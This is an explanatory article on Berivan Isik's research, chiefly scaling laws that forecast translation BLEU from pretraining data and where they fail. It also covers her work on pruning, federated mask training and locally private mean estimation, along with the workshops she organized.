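# Berivan Isik on predicting downstream task performance from scaling laws

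## Who is Berivan Isik, and what is she trying to predict?

Berivan Isik is a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. She has found that the amount of text used in the first stage of a language model's training can sometimes predict how well the model will later do a real task, such as translating from English into French. She has also found that a falling "loss", the usual sign that training is going well, does not guarantee better results on the task.

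Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) reported both results in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, a paper on machine translation that grew out of an internship at Google. Isik has since worked on the same problem for Google's Gemini models.

### Basic concepts

Suppose a cookbook publisher wants software that translates its recipes from English into French. It would probably start from a language model that a developer has already trained on a very large collection of web pages and other text, with no labels or answers attached. This first and largest stage of training is called *pretraining*. Given the words "add a pinch of", the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the piece that actually came next (perhaps "salt") gets a higher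 probability in future. These pieces, called tokens, are words or fragments of words, and researchers measure the size of a pretraining dataset by counting them.

The publisher then trains the model further on a few thousand recipes that human translators have put into French. This is *finetuning*. It is called supervised finetuning when the smaller dataset consists of instructions with example answers, as it does for a chatbot. Translating recipes is the *downstream task*, the job that people use or test the model on after pretraining. Question answering and coding are other common downstream tasks.

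*Cross-entropy loss* measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, or piece of text, so lower is better. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the next token is "salt" and the model gave it a probability of 50%, the loss is about 0.69. At 90% it is about 0.11, and at 100% it is zero. Developers average the loss over many tokens and track it throughout training. "Upstream" loss is the average on pretraining data, and "downstream" loss is the average on task data, here the French recipes.

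A *scaling law* is a formula that predicts loss or performance as the data, the model or the computation grows. To get one, a developer trains several small models, or saves copies of a single model at early points in its training, and fits a curve to the results. A common form for the loss is

L(D) = E + A / D^α

where D is the number of pretraining tokens and E is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches, however much data the developer adds. The fit supplies E, A and α. If α were 0.3, ten times as much text would halve the distance between the loss and its floor, and the next halving would take ten times as much again. Because the loss often follows such a curve closely, developers can extend it to training runs that nobody has yet paid for.

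The publisher, however, wants good French. Translation quality is commonly measured with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with a human one. BLEU and the loss can move in different directions because the loss reflects every change in the model's probabilities, while BLEU scores only the words the model finally produces.

A made-up example with two words shows how. Early on, the finetuned model gives the correct French word a probability of 51% in one place and 10% in another. If it always produces the most probable word, it gets the first right and the second wrong, because some other word there has a probability above 10%. Its average loss is 1.49. After more pretraining, the correct words have probabilities of 45% and 40%, but in each place one wrong word is now more probable. The average loss has improved a lot, to 0.86, but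 the model now gets both words wrong.

Most earlier scaling laws for language models predicted the upstream loss. Isik set out to use the number of pretraining tokens to predict the task score after finetuning. She and her colleagues found that when the pretraining data matched the translation task poorly, the BLEU score sometimes fluctuated or fell as pretraining went on, even though the downstream loss kept improving.

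### Why developers want forecasts

A developer has to choose a model design, a body of text and a training method before a large run begins, and a bad choice means paying for another run. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, describe progress in language models as largely a matter of comparing such choices. They see problems with both of the usual guides, since cross-entropy loss tracks downstream abilities poorly and testing those abilities directly is expensive.

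The established way to limit the expense is to experiment on a small scale first. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) explains that scaling laws let researchers plan a large run from a set of smaller ones. The smaller runs often produce "proxy models", which are cheaper stand-ins for the model the developer intends to build. In a follow-up paper, *The Magic Correlations* (2026), Fan, Paparas and colleagues, with Isik as last-named author, note that developers often use only test results from the pretraining stage to settle important questions, such as which text to keep and which data mixture (the proportions of each source) to use. Developers who do this assume that a model that looks better after pretraining will still look better after finetuning.

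In the publisher's case, a developer might have to choose between two collections of text, one rich in French and one almost entirely English. If the loss fell steadily on both, the developer might conclude from the loss curves that both were worth buying. A reliable forecast of BLEU could show, before the full run, that the English collection would never lead to acceptable French. Isik made the general argument in *Beyond Pretraining Loss* (2025), a seminar talk for Bilkent University in Turkey. According to her abstract, existing scaling laws predict pretraining loss from dataset size and model size, but the loss alone does not capture how the choice of data affects performance on a task.

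Researchers still disagree about how widely such forecasts apply. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics* reports that scores on several popular tests rise predictably with the pretraining budget. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple formula covers every task, because performance improves with scale on some tasks but levels off or gets worse on others.

### Career

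Isik completed her PhD at Stanford University in 2024, advised by Sanmi Koyejo, who works on trustworthy machine learning, and Tsachy Weissman, an information theorist. Her doctoral research was largely on compressing neural networks and on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. During her PhD, she interned twice at Google as a researcher and once at Amazon as an applied scientist, according to an old profile from Stanford Trustworthy AI Research. She also visited Nicolas Papernot's lab at the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, during that time.

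Isik worked on the scaling paper as an intern at Google Research. Four of her five co-authors worked there, and the fifth, Koyejo, had posts at both Google and Stanford. Isik was presenting the results at the Vector Institute by March 2024, and the paper appeared in 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine learning conferences. Her talk titles in October 2024 and early 2025 included the phrase "value of pretraining data". By June 2025 the subtitle had become "Predicting Downstream Performance of LLMs", which she used again at Princeton in November.

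After her doctorate, Isik joined Google, where she worked on pretraining for Gemini, the company's family of large models. She describes that job on her own page as "improving evaluation quality and performance prediction at scale", which is close to the subject of her paper. Several other online profiles still describe this period or an earlier one. The Google Research profile, for example, lists her fields as Gemini data and Gemini evaluations, and refers readers to her personal page for newer information.

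Isik now works on a later stage of training, leading evaluation and measurement for the reinforcement learning of Gemini's coding abilities. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. For code, the reward can depend on whether the program passes a set of tests. She has also been on Gemini's "mid-training" team since its early days as a team for code, and she counts herself a core contributor to Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and Gemini 4. Her two papers on prediction cover training only up to finetuning, so they don't describe what she now measures at Google.

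### The 2024 workshop on theory

Isik has organized a workshop at a major machine learning conference in most years since 2021. These are usually one-day meetings where researchers present short papers, often on unfinished work. Her early workshops, on information theory in 2021 and neural compression in 2023, followed her doctoral interests.

She was lead organizer of the Workshop on Theoretical Foundations of Foundation Models, held in Vienna on 27 July 2024 as part of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A foundation model is a large model, such as a language model or an image generator, that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. ICML's workshop page lists seven co-organizers: Ziteng Sun and Ahmad Beirami of Google, Banghua Zhu of Berkeley, Nezihe Merve Gürel of Delft, Bo Li of Chicago, Enric Boix-Adserà, and her adviser Koyejo.

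Isik's call for papers (2024) listed three themes: efficiency, responsibility and principled foundations. The abstract on the ICML programme links each to a concern about the growth of these models. Larger models consume more energy and cost more to run. Overreliance on AI may deepen existing inequalities and discrimination. Understanding of how the models work internally lagged far behind their success, which makes it harder to hold their makers to account. The organizers wanted to bring together people who build such models and theorists from statistics, information theory, optimization and learning theory.

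The programme was broad. Dan Alistarh, of the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, spoke about compressing GPT-size models using estimates of how sharply the loss function curves as the parameters change. Kamalika Chaudhuri, of the University of California San Diego and Meta, discussed the theory of memorization, a model's tendency to retain particular items from its training data. A shorter talk covered a paper by Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum on models that prove their own answers correct. There were also 58 posters.

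The call for papers invited work on fairness, privacy, and the "principles of model alignment, and safety", where alignment means making an AI system act as people intend. Organizing the workshop doesn't show that Isik shares its speakers' views. She appears to have made no public statement on AI timelines, AI risk or AI governance.

### From theory to evaluation

The TF2M workshop's page (2024) listed ten topics. Several touched on what models can do, but none was evaluation as such, and scaling laws did not appear by name. Both were central to the next workshop for which Isik was lead organizer, *Evaluating the Evolving LLM Lifecycle* (2025). It took place on 7 December 2025 in San Diego, at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Her co-organizers were Beyza Ermis, Nithya Attaluri, Rishi Bommasani, Marius Hobbhahn, Yangjun Ruan and Diyi Yang.

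"Lifecycle" here means the stages from pretraining through finetuning to reinforcement learning. The LLM Eval Workshop aimed to improve evaluation at all of them, and one of its topics was how a result at one stage depends on results at another. Isik and her co-authors took up a version of that question in *The Magic Correlations*, which appeared two months later. The workshop's *Call for Papers* (2025) also asked for work on scaling laws, the potential risks of language models, "emergent abilities" (skills that seem to appear suddenly as models grow) and data contamination (test questions leaking into the training data and inflating scores). Some of the contributed talks were about the tests themselves. One reported that language models can get a question wrong when a tester merely rewords it, and another proposed ways to measure the quality of a benchmark, a standard set of test problems.

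Isik also kept up her older subjects, helping to organize workshops in 2025 on sparsity in language models and on models small enough to run on a phone or similar device. In 2026, though, the teaching and organizing listed on her page is mostly about measurement. She gave a guest lecture in May for a Stanford course called AI Measurement Science, taught a session on evaluating language models at a summer school in Istanbul in July, and co-organized a workshop at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in San Francisco on 9 October.

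That workshop, AIMS's *AI Measurement Science* (2026), started from a complaint about current benchmarks. They typically treat test items as independent samples, the thing being measured as fixed, and the model as passive. The organizers picked out three situations in which those assumptions fail:

- **Interaction.** An AI agent that uses tools over many steps changes its own later circumstances, so its successes and failures are not independent of one another.
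- **Strategic optimization.** Developers train models against known tests, and a score can then rise without a matching rise in ability.
- **Change over time.** The inputs to a deployed system drift, and so can the meaning of the quality that a test was built to measure.

The first two are closely relevant to reinforcement learning for code, where a model may take a long series of actions and is trained to earn a known reward.

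The workshop also had a competition, described in AIMS's *Predictive Evaluation Challenge Opens* (2026). The Stanford laboratory behind the event asked entrants to write code that predicts a model's responses to hidden test questions from a small number of observed responses. If that works, an evaluator would not have to run every model on every question. Isik's scaling laws instead use a model's scores at early points in pretraining to predict its score after much more pretraining.

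## What did her research on compression and federated learning show?

Three papers from Isik's doctoral years deal with limits on storage, communication and privacy. She and her co-authors explained why a compressed neural network should contain many zeros, trained networks across several devices while communicating about one bit per weight, and studied how to average people's data accurately when each person sends only a short, deliberately noisy message. Her 2024 thesis is titled *Statistical methods for efficient and trustworthy machine learning*.

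### Why a compressed network should contain zeros

Most of a neural network's parameters are weights, numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another. Engineers can often replace most of the weights with zeros, which is called pruning, and lose little accuracy. In *An Information-Theoretic Justification for Model Pruning*, Isik, Weissman and No (2021) asked how far any method could compress a network and whether the best method would have to involve pruning.

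They used rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that covers compression with some loss of detail, as in a JPEG image. Here the rate is the number of bits stored per weight, and the distortion is the average error in the stored weights. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the fewest bits per weight that any method can use while keeping the average error at or below D. Calculating it requires a measure of error and a probability distribution for the weights.

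For the error, they took the average absolute difference between the original and stored weights, after rescaling each layer of the network. For the distribution, they chose the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides:

f(u) = (λ/2) e^(−λ|u|)

Here 1/λ is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. This curve fitted the weights of four standard image-recognition networks better than the Gaussian, or bell curve, that earlier work had assumed. The rate-distortion function, in bits, is then

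R(D) = log₂(1/(λD)) for D up to 1/λ

and zero for any larger D, because storing nothing and treating every weight as zero already gives an average error of 1/λ. Below that point, each halving of the error costs one more bit per weight.

The same calculation shows that in the best possible scheme, a fraction (λD)² of the stored weights are exactly zero. If the permitted error is half the average size of a weight, a quarter of the stored weights should be zero, and storage takes one bit per weight. If the permitted error is 90% of the average size, 81% should be zero, and storage takes about 0.15 bits per weight. Under these assumptions, a method that never produces zeros cannot reach the limit.

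The theory's textbook compression method is impractical because it searches a list of candidate networks that grows exponentially with the number of weights. Laplace-distributed weights allow a shortcut, because the errors left by an optimal rough description also follow a Laplace distribution, but a narrower one. An encoder can therefore describe the weights roughly, describe the errors in the same way, and keep repeating this on the remaining errors without wasting bits.

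SuRP (Successive Refinement for Pruning) starts from a copy of the network in which every weight is zero. At each step, the encoder picks one large positive weight and one large negative weight and sends only their positions. The decoder adds (1/λ) ln(n/2β) at the first position and subtracts it at the second, where n is the number of weights and β is set to ln n. The encoder subtracts these changes from the values it still has to describe, both sides increase λ slightly so that the next step is smaller, and the process repeats. If it stops early, every weight the encoder never picked is still zero. Isik and her coauthors proved that, for a very large network with Laplace-distributed weights, a single step reduces the error by as much per bit as the theory allows.

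They tested SuRP on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using four networks and retraining after each cycle of pruning. SuRP was more accurate than the five other pruning methods at every level tested, but the margins varied widely. With 79% of the weights removed from ResNet-20, SuRP's accuracy was 91.4% and the next best method's was 87.6%. With 99.88% removed from VGG-16, the figures were 85.0% and 84.9%. On the larger ImageNet collection, SuRP roughly tied with an existing method, scoring 75.54% against 75.60% with 80% of the weights removed, and 73.95% against 73.90% with 90% removed. Because retraining changes the surviving weights, these results measure how well SuRP chooses which weights to remove more than how many bits it saves.

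#### Does a small error in the weights mean a small error in the output?

Users care about a network's output, but in a deep network, the effect of a change in the weights on the output is too complicated to calculate directly. The authors instead proved an upper bound on the change in output, which they calculated by adding up the relative error in each layer and multiplying the total by the sizes of all the layers.

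The bound can be very loose. If each of ten layers had a size of 3, the multiplier would be 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, so even a 1% error in each layer would permit an enormous change in the output, though the real change might be tiny. The theorem also measures a layer's error by the worst column in its table of weights, while SuRP works on the average error over all weights. The proof covers fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, but the tests used convolutional networks. The evidence that SuRP preserves accuracy therefore comes from the tests, not the bound.

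#### Do real weights follow a Laplace distribution?

The Laplace fit was already uneven in 2021. According to an appendix, layers near a network's input looked more Gaussian, while those near the output looked Laplace and dominated the total because they had more weights. Later findings have been mixed. *The Larger the Merrier?* (2025), an analysis of pruning large models for use over wireless networks, keeps the Laplace assumption and reports that it fits better than a Gaussian.

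*WaterSIC* (2026) found the reverse for most weights in Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. For five of the seven types of weight matrix, the Gaussian fit better in at least 30 of the 32 layers. The other two types, the "query" and "key" matrices, which help determine which earlier words the model attends to, were sometimes closer to Laplace. The pattern was the same in two newer Llama models.

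This matters because the zeros come from the Laplace assumption. In the textbook case of Gaussian weights and squared error, the best stored values have no cluster at exactly zero. The findings may still be compatible, because pooling Gaussian distributions of different widths can produce a sharp peak and long tails, and the 2021 paper pooled its layers. But the argument that good compression must include pruning is weaker for a language model compressed one matrix at a time.

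### Training across devices with one bit per weight

A phone company could use federated learning to improve a keyboard's suggestions without collecting what people type. In the standard version, each phone, called a client, downloads the shared model, trains it on local data and sends the changes to a server, which averages them across phones. This repeats for many rounds, and sending the changes is often the bottleneck.

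The usual remedy is to compress the changes. In the pruning paper, Isik and colleagues had used SuRP for this in a small test on handwritten digits. It matched a rival method's accuracy while sending about a tenth as much data, assuming a simple encoding for the rival. *Sparse Random Networks for Communication-Efficient Federated Learning* (Isik, Pase and colleagues, 2022) instead left the weights untrained. Earlier researchers had found that a large network with random weights contains smaller networks that perform well. The paper's method, FedPM (Federated Probabilistic Mask Training), has the clients search together for one of these smaller networks.

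Before training, the server picks a random seed, a short number from which every client can generate the same random weights. The weights then stay frozen. A round of training goes as follows:

1. The server sends the clients a probability for each weight, which is the current estimate of how likely that weight is to be worth keeping.
2. Each client draws a mask of ones and zeros from these probabilities. A one keeps the weight and a zero removes it.
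3. The client runs its own data through the network that remains, measures the error and adjusts the probabilities to reduce it. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times.
4. The client draws a final mask from its adjusted probabilities and sends that to the server.
5. The server averages the masks. If seven of ten clients sent a one for some weight, its new probability is 0.7.

The average of the masks is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the average of the clients' probabilities, and the noise shrinks as more clients take part. With ten clients, the expected squared error is at most 0.025 per weight.

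For a network with one million weights, sending an ordinary 32-bit number for each would take 4 megabytes per client per round. A mask uses one bit per weight, so it takes at most 125 kilobytes. If the mask has unequal numbers of ones and zeros, standard coding shrinks it further, to about 90 kilobytes when 20% are ones. Only the clients' uploads shrink this way, since the server still sends back a probability for each weight. The finished model is also small, because the seed and one mask are enough to rebuild it.

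Isik and her coauthors tested FedPM on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes), and two sets of handwritten characters, MNIST and EMNIST. With ten clients and data divided evenly among them, FedPM was more accurate on all four than six other methods that also send roughly one bit per weight.

They then made the problem harder on CIFAR-10. Each client saw only a few of the ten classes, and only some clients took part in each round. For rounds with missing clients, the server kept a running count of the ones and zeros from several rounds before starting afresh, so that one unrepresentative group could not overturn everything. The accuracies after 200 rounds were:

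| Clients taking part per round | FedPM, up to 4 classes each | Best rival, up to 4 classes each | FedPM, up to 2 classes each | Best rival, up to 2 classes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 74.8% | 73.9% | 64.3% | 53.5% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 66.5% | 55.6% | 46.4% |
| 20% | 61.7% | 56.7% | 37.2% | 38.0% |
| 10% | 49.6% | 40.5% | 27.7% | 24.3% |

FedPM scored highest in seven of the eight settings. In the eighth, with two classes and 20% of clients participating, three other methods scored slightly higher. The total number of clients also varied between 10 and 100, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of participation. FedPM didn't always use the fewest bits, either. Its masks averaged about 0.86 bits per weight when all clients took part but nearly 1 bit at 10% participation, while two of the other methods stayed at 0.885.

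#### Later work on masks

Mestoukirdi, Esrafilian and colleagues (2023), in *Communication-Efficient Federated Learning via Regularized Sparse Random Networks*, argued that earlier stochastic methods did not find sparse enough networks. They added a training penalty that favours masks that are easier to compress.

A more basic objection is that FedPM was compared only with other heavily compressed methods. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *FedBiF* that mask methods, including FedPM, generally perform worse than ordinary federated learning without compression. Their method stores each weight in several bits and lets clients change one of those bits per round, so clients still send one bit per weight but the weights themselves can improve. On evenly spread CIFAR-10 data, it scored 77.4%, against 78.1% without compression. They did not test FedPM, so their results don't measure how far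 it falls short.

Clients can also send far less than one bit per weight. *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes* (2026) uses FedPM as a case study for a technique called relative entropy coding. The server already knows the probabilities it sent out, so a client only needs to encode the difference between those and its own. As training settles down, the two sets of probabilities converge and the messages get shorter. The largest reported reduction is 82-fold compared with sending the mask directly, which would bring the 125 kilobytes in the example down to about 1.5.

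### Averaging data that each person has disguised

Keeping data on a phone does not make federated learning private, since the messages to the server can still reveal something about the data. The strongest protection is for each person to add randomness before sending anything. Local differential privacy is a way to measure how much protection this gives. A method satisfies it at level ε if, for any two values x and x′ that a person might hold and any message y,

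P(y | x) ≤ e^ε · P(y | x′)

In other words, no message can be more than e^ε times as likely under one value as under another. Suppose a survey asks an embarrassing yes-or-no question, and each respondent tells the truth with 75% probability and lies otherwise. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Nobody can be sure of any one respondent's true answer, but with thousands of answers the surveyor can correct for the lies and estimate the true share of people whose answer is yes. A smaller ε means more privacy and a less accurate estimate.

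*Exact Optimality of Communication-Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs in Distributed Mean Estimation* (Isik, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies how a server can estimate the average of vectors held by n users. Each vector contains d numbers, such as a proposed change to a model, and is scaled to a length of one. Each user may send only b bits and must satisfy local differential privacy, and the estimate must be right on average. The aim is to minimize the worst-case expected squared error.

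Researchers already had an exactly optimal method, PrivUnit, for cases with no limit on bits, but only "order-optimal" methods for cases with a limit. An order-optimal method's error grows at the right rate as the problem gets larger but may be several times the minimum.

#### The shared random codebook

The user and the server use the same random seed to generate the same codebook, a list of 2^b possible answers, where b is the number of bits the user sends. Three bits allow eight entries. The user sends the position of one entry, and the server looks it up. The entries are the corners of a randomly rotated simplex (a triangle when there are three), which puts them as far apart as possible. This arrangement works only when there are fewer entries than dimensions.

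The user chooses which entry to send at random, because always sending the one closest to the true data would reveal too much. Each of the k closest entries is e^ε times as likely to be sent as each of the others. With eight entries, ε = 3 and k = 1, the user sends the closest entry about 74% of the time and each of the others about 3.7% of the time. Sending the more distant entries shrinks the result on average, so the entries are made longer than the original data by just enough to cancel the shrinkage.

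Isik and her coauthors proved that some codebook can match any other way of using shared randomness, and that a codebook that treats all directions alike can always do at least as well as one that does not. They also proved that, for a randomly rotated simplex codebook, the "k closest" rule with a suitable k has the smallest error of any unbiased rule that meets the privacy condition. They conjectured, but did not prove, that the simplex is the best codebook and that the "k closest" rule is best for every codebook that treats all directions alike. The "exact optimality" in the title is therefore proven only among schemes that use the simplex, and not yet among all schemes with the same privacy and number of bits.

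In simulations with 5,000 users and 500 dimensions, the method had clearly lower error than two competing order-optimal methods and came close to PrivUnit, even with few bits. The data were artificial, and the researchers did not train a model with the method.

Later researchers have sought exact results for related problems. *One-Shot Coding and Applications* (2025) shows how to compress PrivUnit while exactly reproducing its random output, which earlier compressed versions only approximated. This doesn't settle the conjectures, which concern the lowest error possible with a fixed number of bits. *Strict Optimality of Frequency and Distribution Estimation Under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) studies how to count the people who hold each of d possible values. It shows that an optimal method needs at most log₂(d(d−1)/2 + 1) bits per person, or about 19 bits for a thousand possible values,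 but leaves open whether fewer would be enough.

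## Can translation quality be predicted from the amount of pretraining data?

Translation quality can often be predicted from the amount of pretraining data if the pretraining text suits the task. In their 2024 paper on translation, Isik and colleagues fitted a simple curve to a model's early BLEU scores and used it to predict the later ones. This worked whenever the pretraining text included the language the model had to write. When the text contained no French, English-to-French scores followed the curve for a while and then deviated from it, and more pretraining sometimes lowered them.

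### The experiment

The models were versions of T5, a Google design in which one half of the network processes the source text and the other half generates the output. They had either 770 million or 3 billion parameters. The pretraining text came from MC4, a multilingual collection of web pages, and was in English, German, French or Romanian. Some models were pretrained on only one of these languages, and others on a mixture, usually half English and half the language they would later translate into.

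A full pretraining run covered about 131 billion tokens. The Romanian-only run stopped at about 67 billion to avoid repeating text. Because no text was repeated, each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through) was in effect a model pretrained on a smaller dataset, so one run provided models for a range of dataset sizes.

Isik and colleagues then finetuned the checkpoints to translate from English into German, French or Romanian. They used three sizes of finetuning dataset for each language, from 625,000 tokens for the smallest Romanian set to 21 billion for the largest French one. For comparison, they also trained models on the translation data without pretraining.

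### How BLEU works

The short word sequences that BLEU compares are one to four words long. The formula is

BLEU = 100 × brevity penalty × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ is the share of the machine's single words that also appear in the human translation, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on. The brevity penalty lowers the score of translations that are too short. Without it, a system could do well by writing only the few words it was sure of.

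Suppose the cookbook's human translator renders "add a pinch of salt" as "ajoutez une pincée de sel", and the machine writes "ajoutez une pincée de sucre" (sugar). Four of the machine's five words match, along with three of four pairs, two of three triples and one of two four-word sequences, for a score of 67. If the machine instead gets only the middle word wrong and writes "ajoutez une cuillère de sel" (a spoonful of salt), no three-word sequence matches and the score is zero. Researchers therefore pool the counts over a whole test set.

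BLEU also gives no credit for a good synonym. Partly for this reason, many researchers use COMET as well, a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation. In the T5 experiments, COMET scores rose and fluctuated in much the same way as BLEU scores.

### The two formulas

The formula for the translation score is

f(D) = (log(A · D^α))^β

where D is the number of pretraining tokens and the fit supplies A, α and β. The expression inside the outer brackets equals log A + α log D. If β is 1, every tenfold increase in pretraining data therefore adds the same number of BLEU points. If β is below 1, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

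For the downstream loss, the paper uses the usual law for upstream loss, L(D) = E + A / D^α, with its own values of A and α. The researchers fitted both curves to the four checkpoints with the least pretraining and tested them on the later checkpoints.

Take English to German, with pretraining text that was half English and half German. With 6 million finetuning tokens, the published coefficients are log A = −180.75, α = 9.00 and β = 0.75. At 10 billion pretraining tokens, the natural logarithm of D is 23.03, so the expression in brackets is 9.00 × 23.03 − 180.75, or about 26.5. Raising that to the power 0.75 gives a BLEU score of 11.7. At 131 billion tokens, the same calculation gives 18.7. (The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but base 10 would make the expression negative.)

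The table repeats the calculation for the smallest and largest finetuning sets in each language. The scores are calculated from the fitted curves, not measured. Rounding in the published coefficients could shift the German and French scores for the largest sets by a few points, but it would hardly change the size of the rise.

| Translation from English into | Finetuning tokens | BLEU at 10 billion pretraining tokens | BLEU at 131 billion |
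|---|---|---|---|
| German | 6 million | 12 | 19 |
| German | 3 billion | 30 | 32 |
| French | 42 million | 27 | 35 |
| French | 21 billion | 40 | 41 |
| Romanian | 625,000 | 7 | 17 |
| Romanian | 312 million | 23 | 30 |

Isik and colleagues conclude that pretraining has little or no value when the finetuning set is large enough. The German and French curves support this. The Romanian curve still rises by about seven points with the largest finetuning set, perhaps because that set is much smaller than the largest German and French sets. The cookbook publisher, with only a few thousand translated recipes, would be at the small end of the range, where pretraining helps most.

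### Where the BLEU formula fails

The formula sometimes failed for translation from English to French. When the larger model was pretrained only on English and then finetuned on 42 million or 210 million tokens of English-to-French data, its BLEU score followed the formula up to a certain amount of pretraining and then fluctuated or fell, while the downstream loss kept falling smoothly. German-only and Romanian-only pretraining led to the same failure, but French-only pretraining did not.

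The 770-million-parameter model also broke from the curve after English-only pretraining, and COMET scores fluctuated too, so the problem doesn't seem specific to one model or score. BLEU's penalty for short translations didn't apply in any of the experiments, so the models were losing points because they matched fewer of the human translator's words and phrases.

The published loss coefficients show how misleading the loss could be. With 42 million finetuning tokens, the fitted loss falls by about 23% between 10 billion and 131 billion pretraining tokens when pretraining is English-only, but by only about 10% when it is half English and half French. A developer who compared the runs by their rate of improvement would think the English-only run was going better.

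The *level* of the loss was more informative. At 131 billion tokens, the loss for the mixture was about half that for English alone, so a developer comparing the two datasets by downstream loss would still have picked the right one. But the developer could not have told from the loss that adding more English had stopped helping.

#### An earlier claim about loss and BLEU

Gordon, Duh and Kaplan (2021), in *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, had found a much tidier relationship:

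BLEU ≈ C · e^(−kL)

Here L is the loss, and C and k are constants for a given pair of languages and way of splitting text into tokens. If this formula always held, a lower loss would mean a higher BLEU score, and a prediction of one could be converted into a prediction of the other.

It makes some intuitive sense, because BLEU is built from shares of matching words, and e^(−L) is a kind of average probability that the model gives to the correct next token. That is roughly the share of words the model would get right if it chose them at random according to its own probabilities. But as Gordon and colleagues point out, real translation systems search for a likely sentence instead of choosing words at random, and BLEU also counts matches of longer word sequences.

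In the T5 experiments, BLEU improved as downstream loss fell for English-to-German translation, but for English-to-French the relationship was sometimes close to arbitrary. Isik and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the exponential rule. They note that *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, a study of how translation models improve with size, had also suggested that BLEU does not always improve when loss does.

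Gordon and colleagues' experiments were quite different, though. They trained small models, with at most 56 million parameters, directly on translations from Russian, German and Chinese into English. They did no pretraining, so there was no pretraining data to mismatch the task. They also warned that the relationship becomes noisier when BLEU is below 15. Their rule may well hold for models trained only on translations but fail for models pretrained on other data.

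### Measuring data-task alignment

The paper's explanation for the French failure is poor data-task alignment, meaning that the pretraining data did not match the downstream task closely enough. Its measure of this for translation is

alignment score = P_s · P_t + 0.7 · P_s + 0.8 · P_t

where P_s is the proportion of the pretraining data in the source language (the one the model reads) and P_t is the proportion in the target language (the one it writes). An even mixture of English and French scores 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.40 = 1 for English to French. English alone scores 0.7, French alone scores 0.8, and German alone scores 0.

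The target language has the larger weight, which fits the results. Pretraining on German or French alone worked almost as well as an even mixture with English, while pretraining on English alone was clearly worse. The authors suggest this is because the model has to generate text in the target language, but they leave the question to future work.

If the score captured what matters, one would expect the BLEU formula to hold above some threshold and fail below it. The results for the larger model don't show this:

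| Pretraining data | Alignment score | English to German | English to French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half English, half target language | 1 | Formula fits | Formula fits |
| Target language only | 0.8 | Formula fits | Formula fits |
| English only | 0.7 | Formula fits | Formula breaks |
| One language that is neither English nor the target | 0 | Formula fits | Formula breaks |

The formula fits English-to-German translation even when the model was pretrained only on French or only on Romanian, which gives an alignment score of 0. But it doesn't fit English-to-French translation at a score of 0.7, so no single threshold can separate the cases where it fits from those where it doesn't. The score depends only on the proportions of the two languages being translated, so it can't reflect how similar a third language is to either of them, how good the text is, or whether it covers the same subjects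 as the translations. Isik and colleagues acknowledge that a more linguistic approach to data-task alignment could explain more.

The score is still a reasonable rough guide to which data will give better translations, but a developer can't use it to judge whether the results will be predictable.

### Judging a pretraining dataset

The authors turned their findings into a procedure for deciding whether a pretraining dataset is worth using:

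1. Pretrain on the dataset for as long as the budget allows, without repeating text, and save checkpoints along the way.
2. Finetune some of the checkpoints on the task and record the BLEU score of each, in preference to the loss.
3. Once there are at least three scores, try to fit the BLEU formula.
4. If the scores go up and down, the formula can't fit, and the data may be a poor match for the task. Compare the best checkpoint with a model trained on the task without any pretraining.
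5. If the formula fits, use it to predict the score after more pretraining. Stop if the prediction is too low. Otherwise continue until the model reaches the target, or until the scores depart from the curve.

This procedure can fail because a good early fit does not guarantee that later scores will follow the formula. In the failed French runs, the scores followed it at first, so a forecast from the first few checkpoints would have been too optimistic. The developer would discover this only after doing the extra pretraining. Such failures may be common on other tasks too. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), a meta-analysis, reports predictable scaling in only 39% of cases.

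A good fit doesn't show that the pretraining data are good. The formula fits English-to-German translation scores after French-only pretraining, but nobody would choose French alone over a mixture containing German. The developer has to look at the predicted score as well as the shape of the curve.

Testing checkpoints also takes compute. For the 3-billion-parameter model, a full pretraining run took 15 to 20 hours on a large block of Google's AI chips, and finetuning took 5 to 7 hours. If that is the time for one checkpoint, finetuning four of them would take longer than the whole pretraining run. Finetuning would take less time relative to pretraining in much longer runs, where a forecast is also most useful.

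### Does the formula work for other tasks?

The paper's appendix applies the BLEU formula to SuperGLUE, a 2019 collection of English language-understanding tests. The researchers took the 3-billion-parameter model with English-only pretraining, finetuned its checkpoints on SuperGLUE, and plotted scores on seven tasks. They report that the formula also describes scores on question answering (BoolQ and MultiRC), choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event (COPA), reading comprehension (ReCoRD), and judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE). Their list does not include the other two tasks, CommitmentBank and Word-in-Context.

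The evidence from SuperGLUE is much weaker than the evidence from translation. The paper gives no coefficients or prediction errors for SuperGLUE, and the experiment used only one pretraining dataset, so it provides little information about data-task alignment. The formula also doesn't account for guessing, which can get about half the answers right on a test of yes-or-no questions such as BoolQ.

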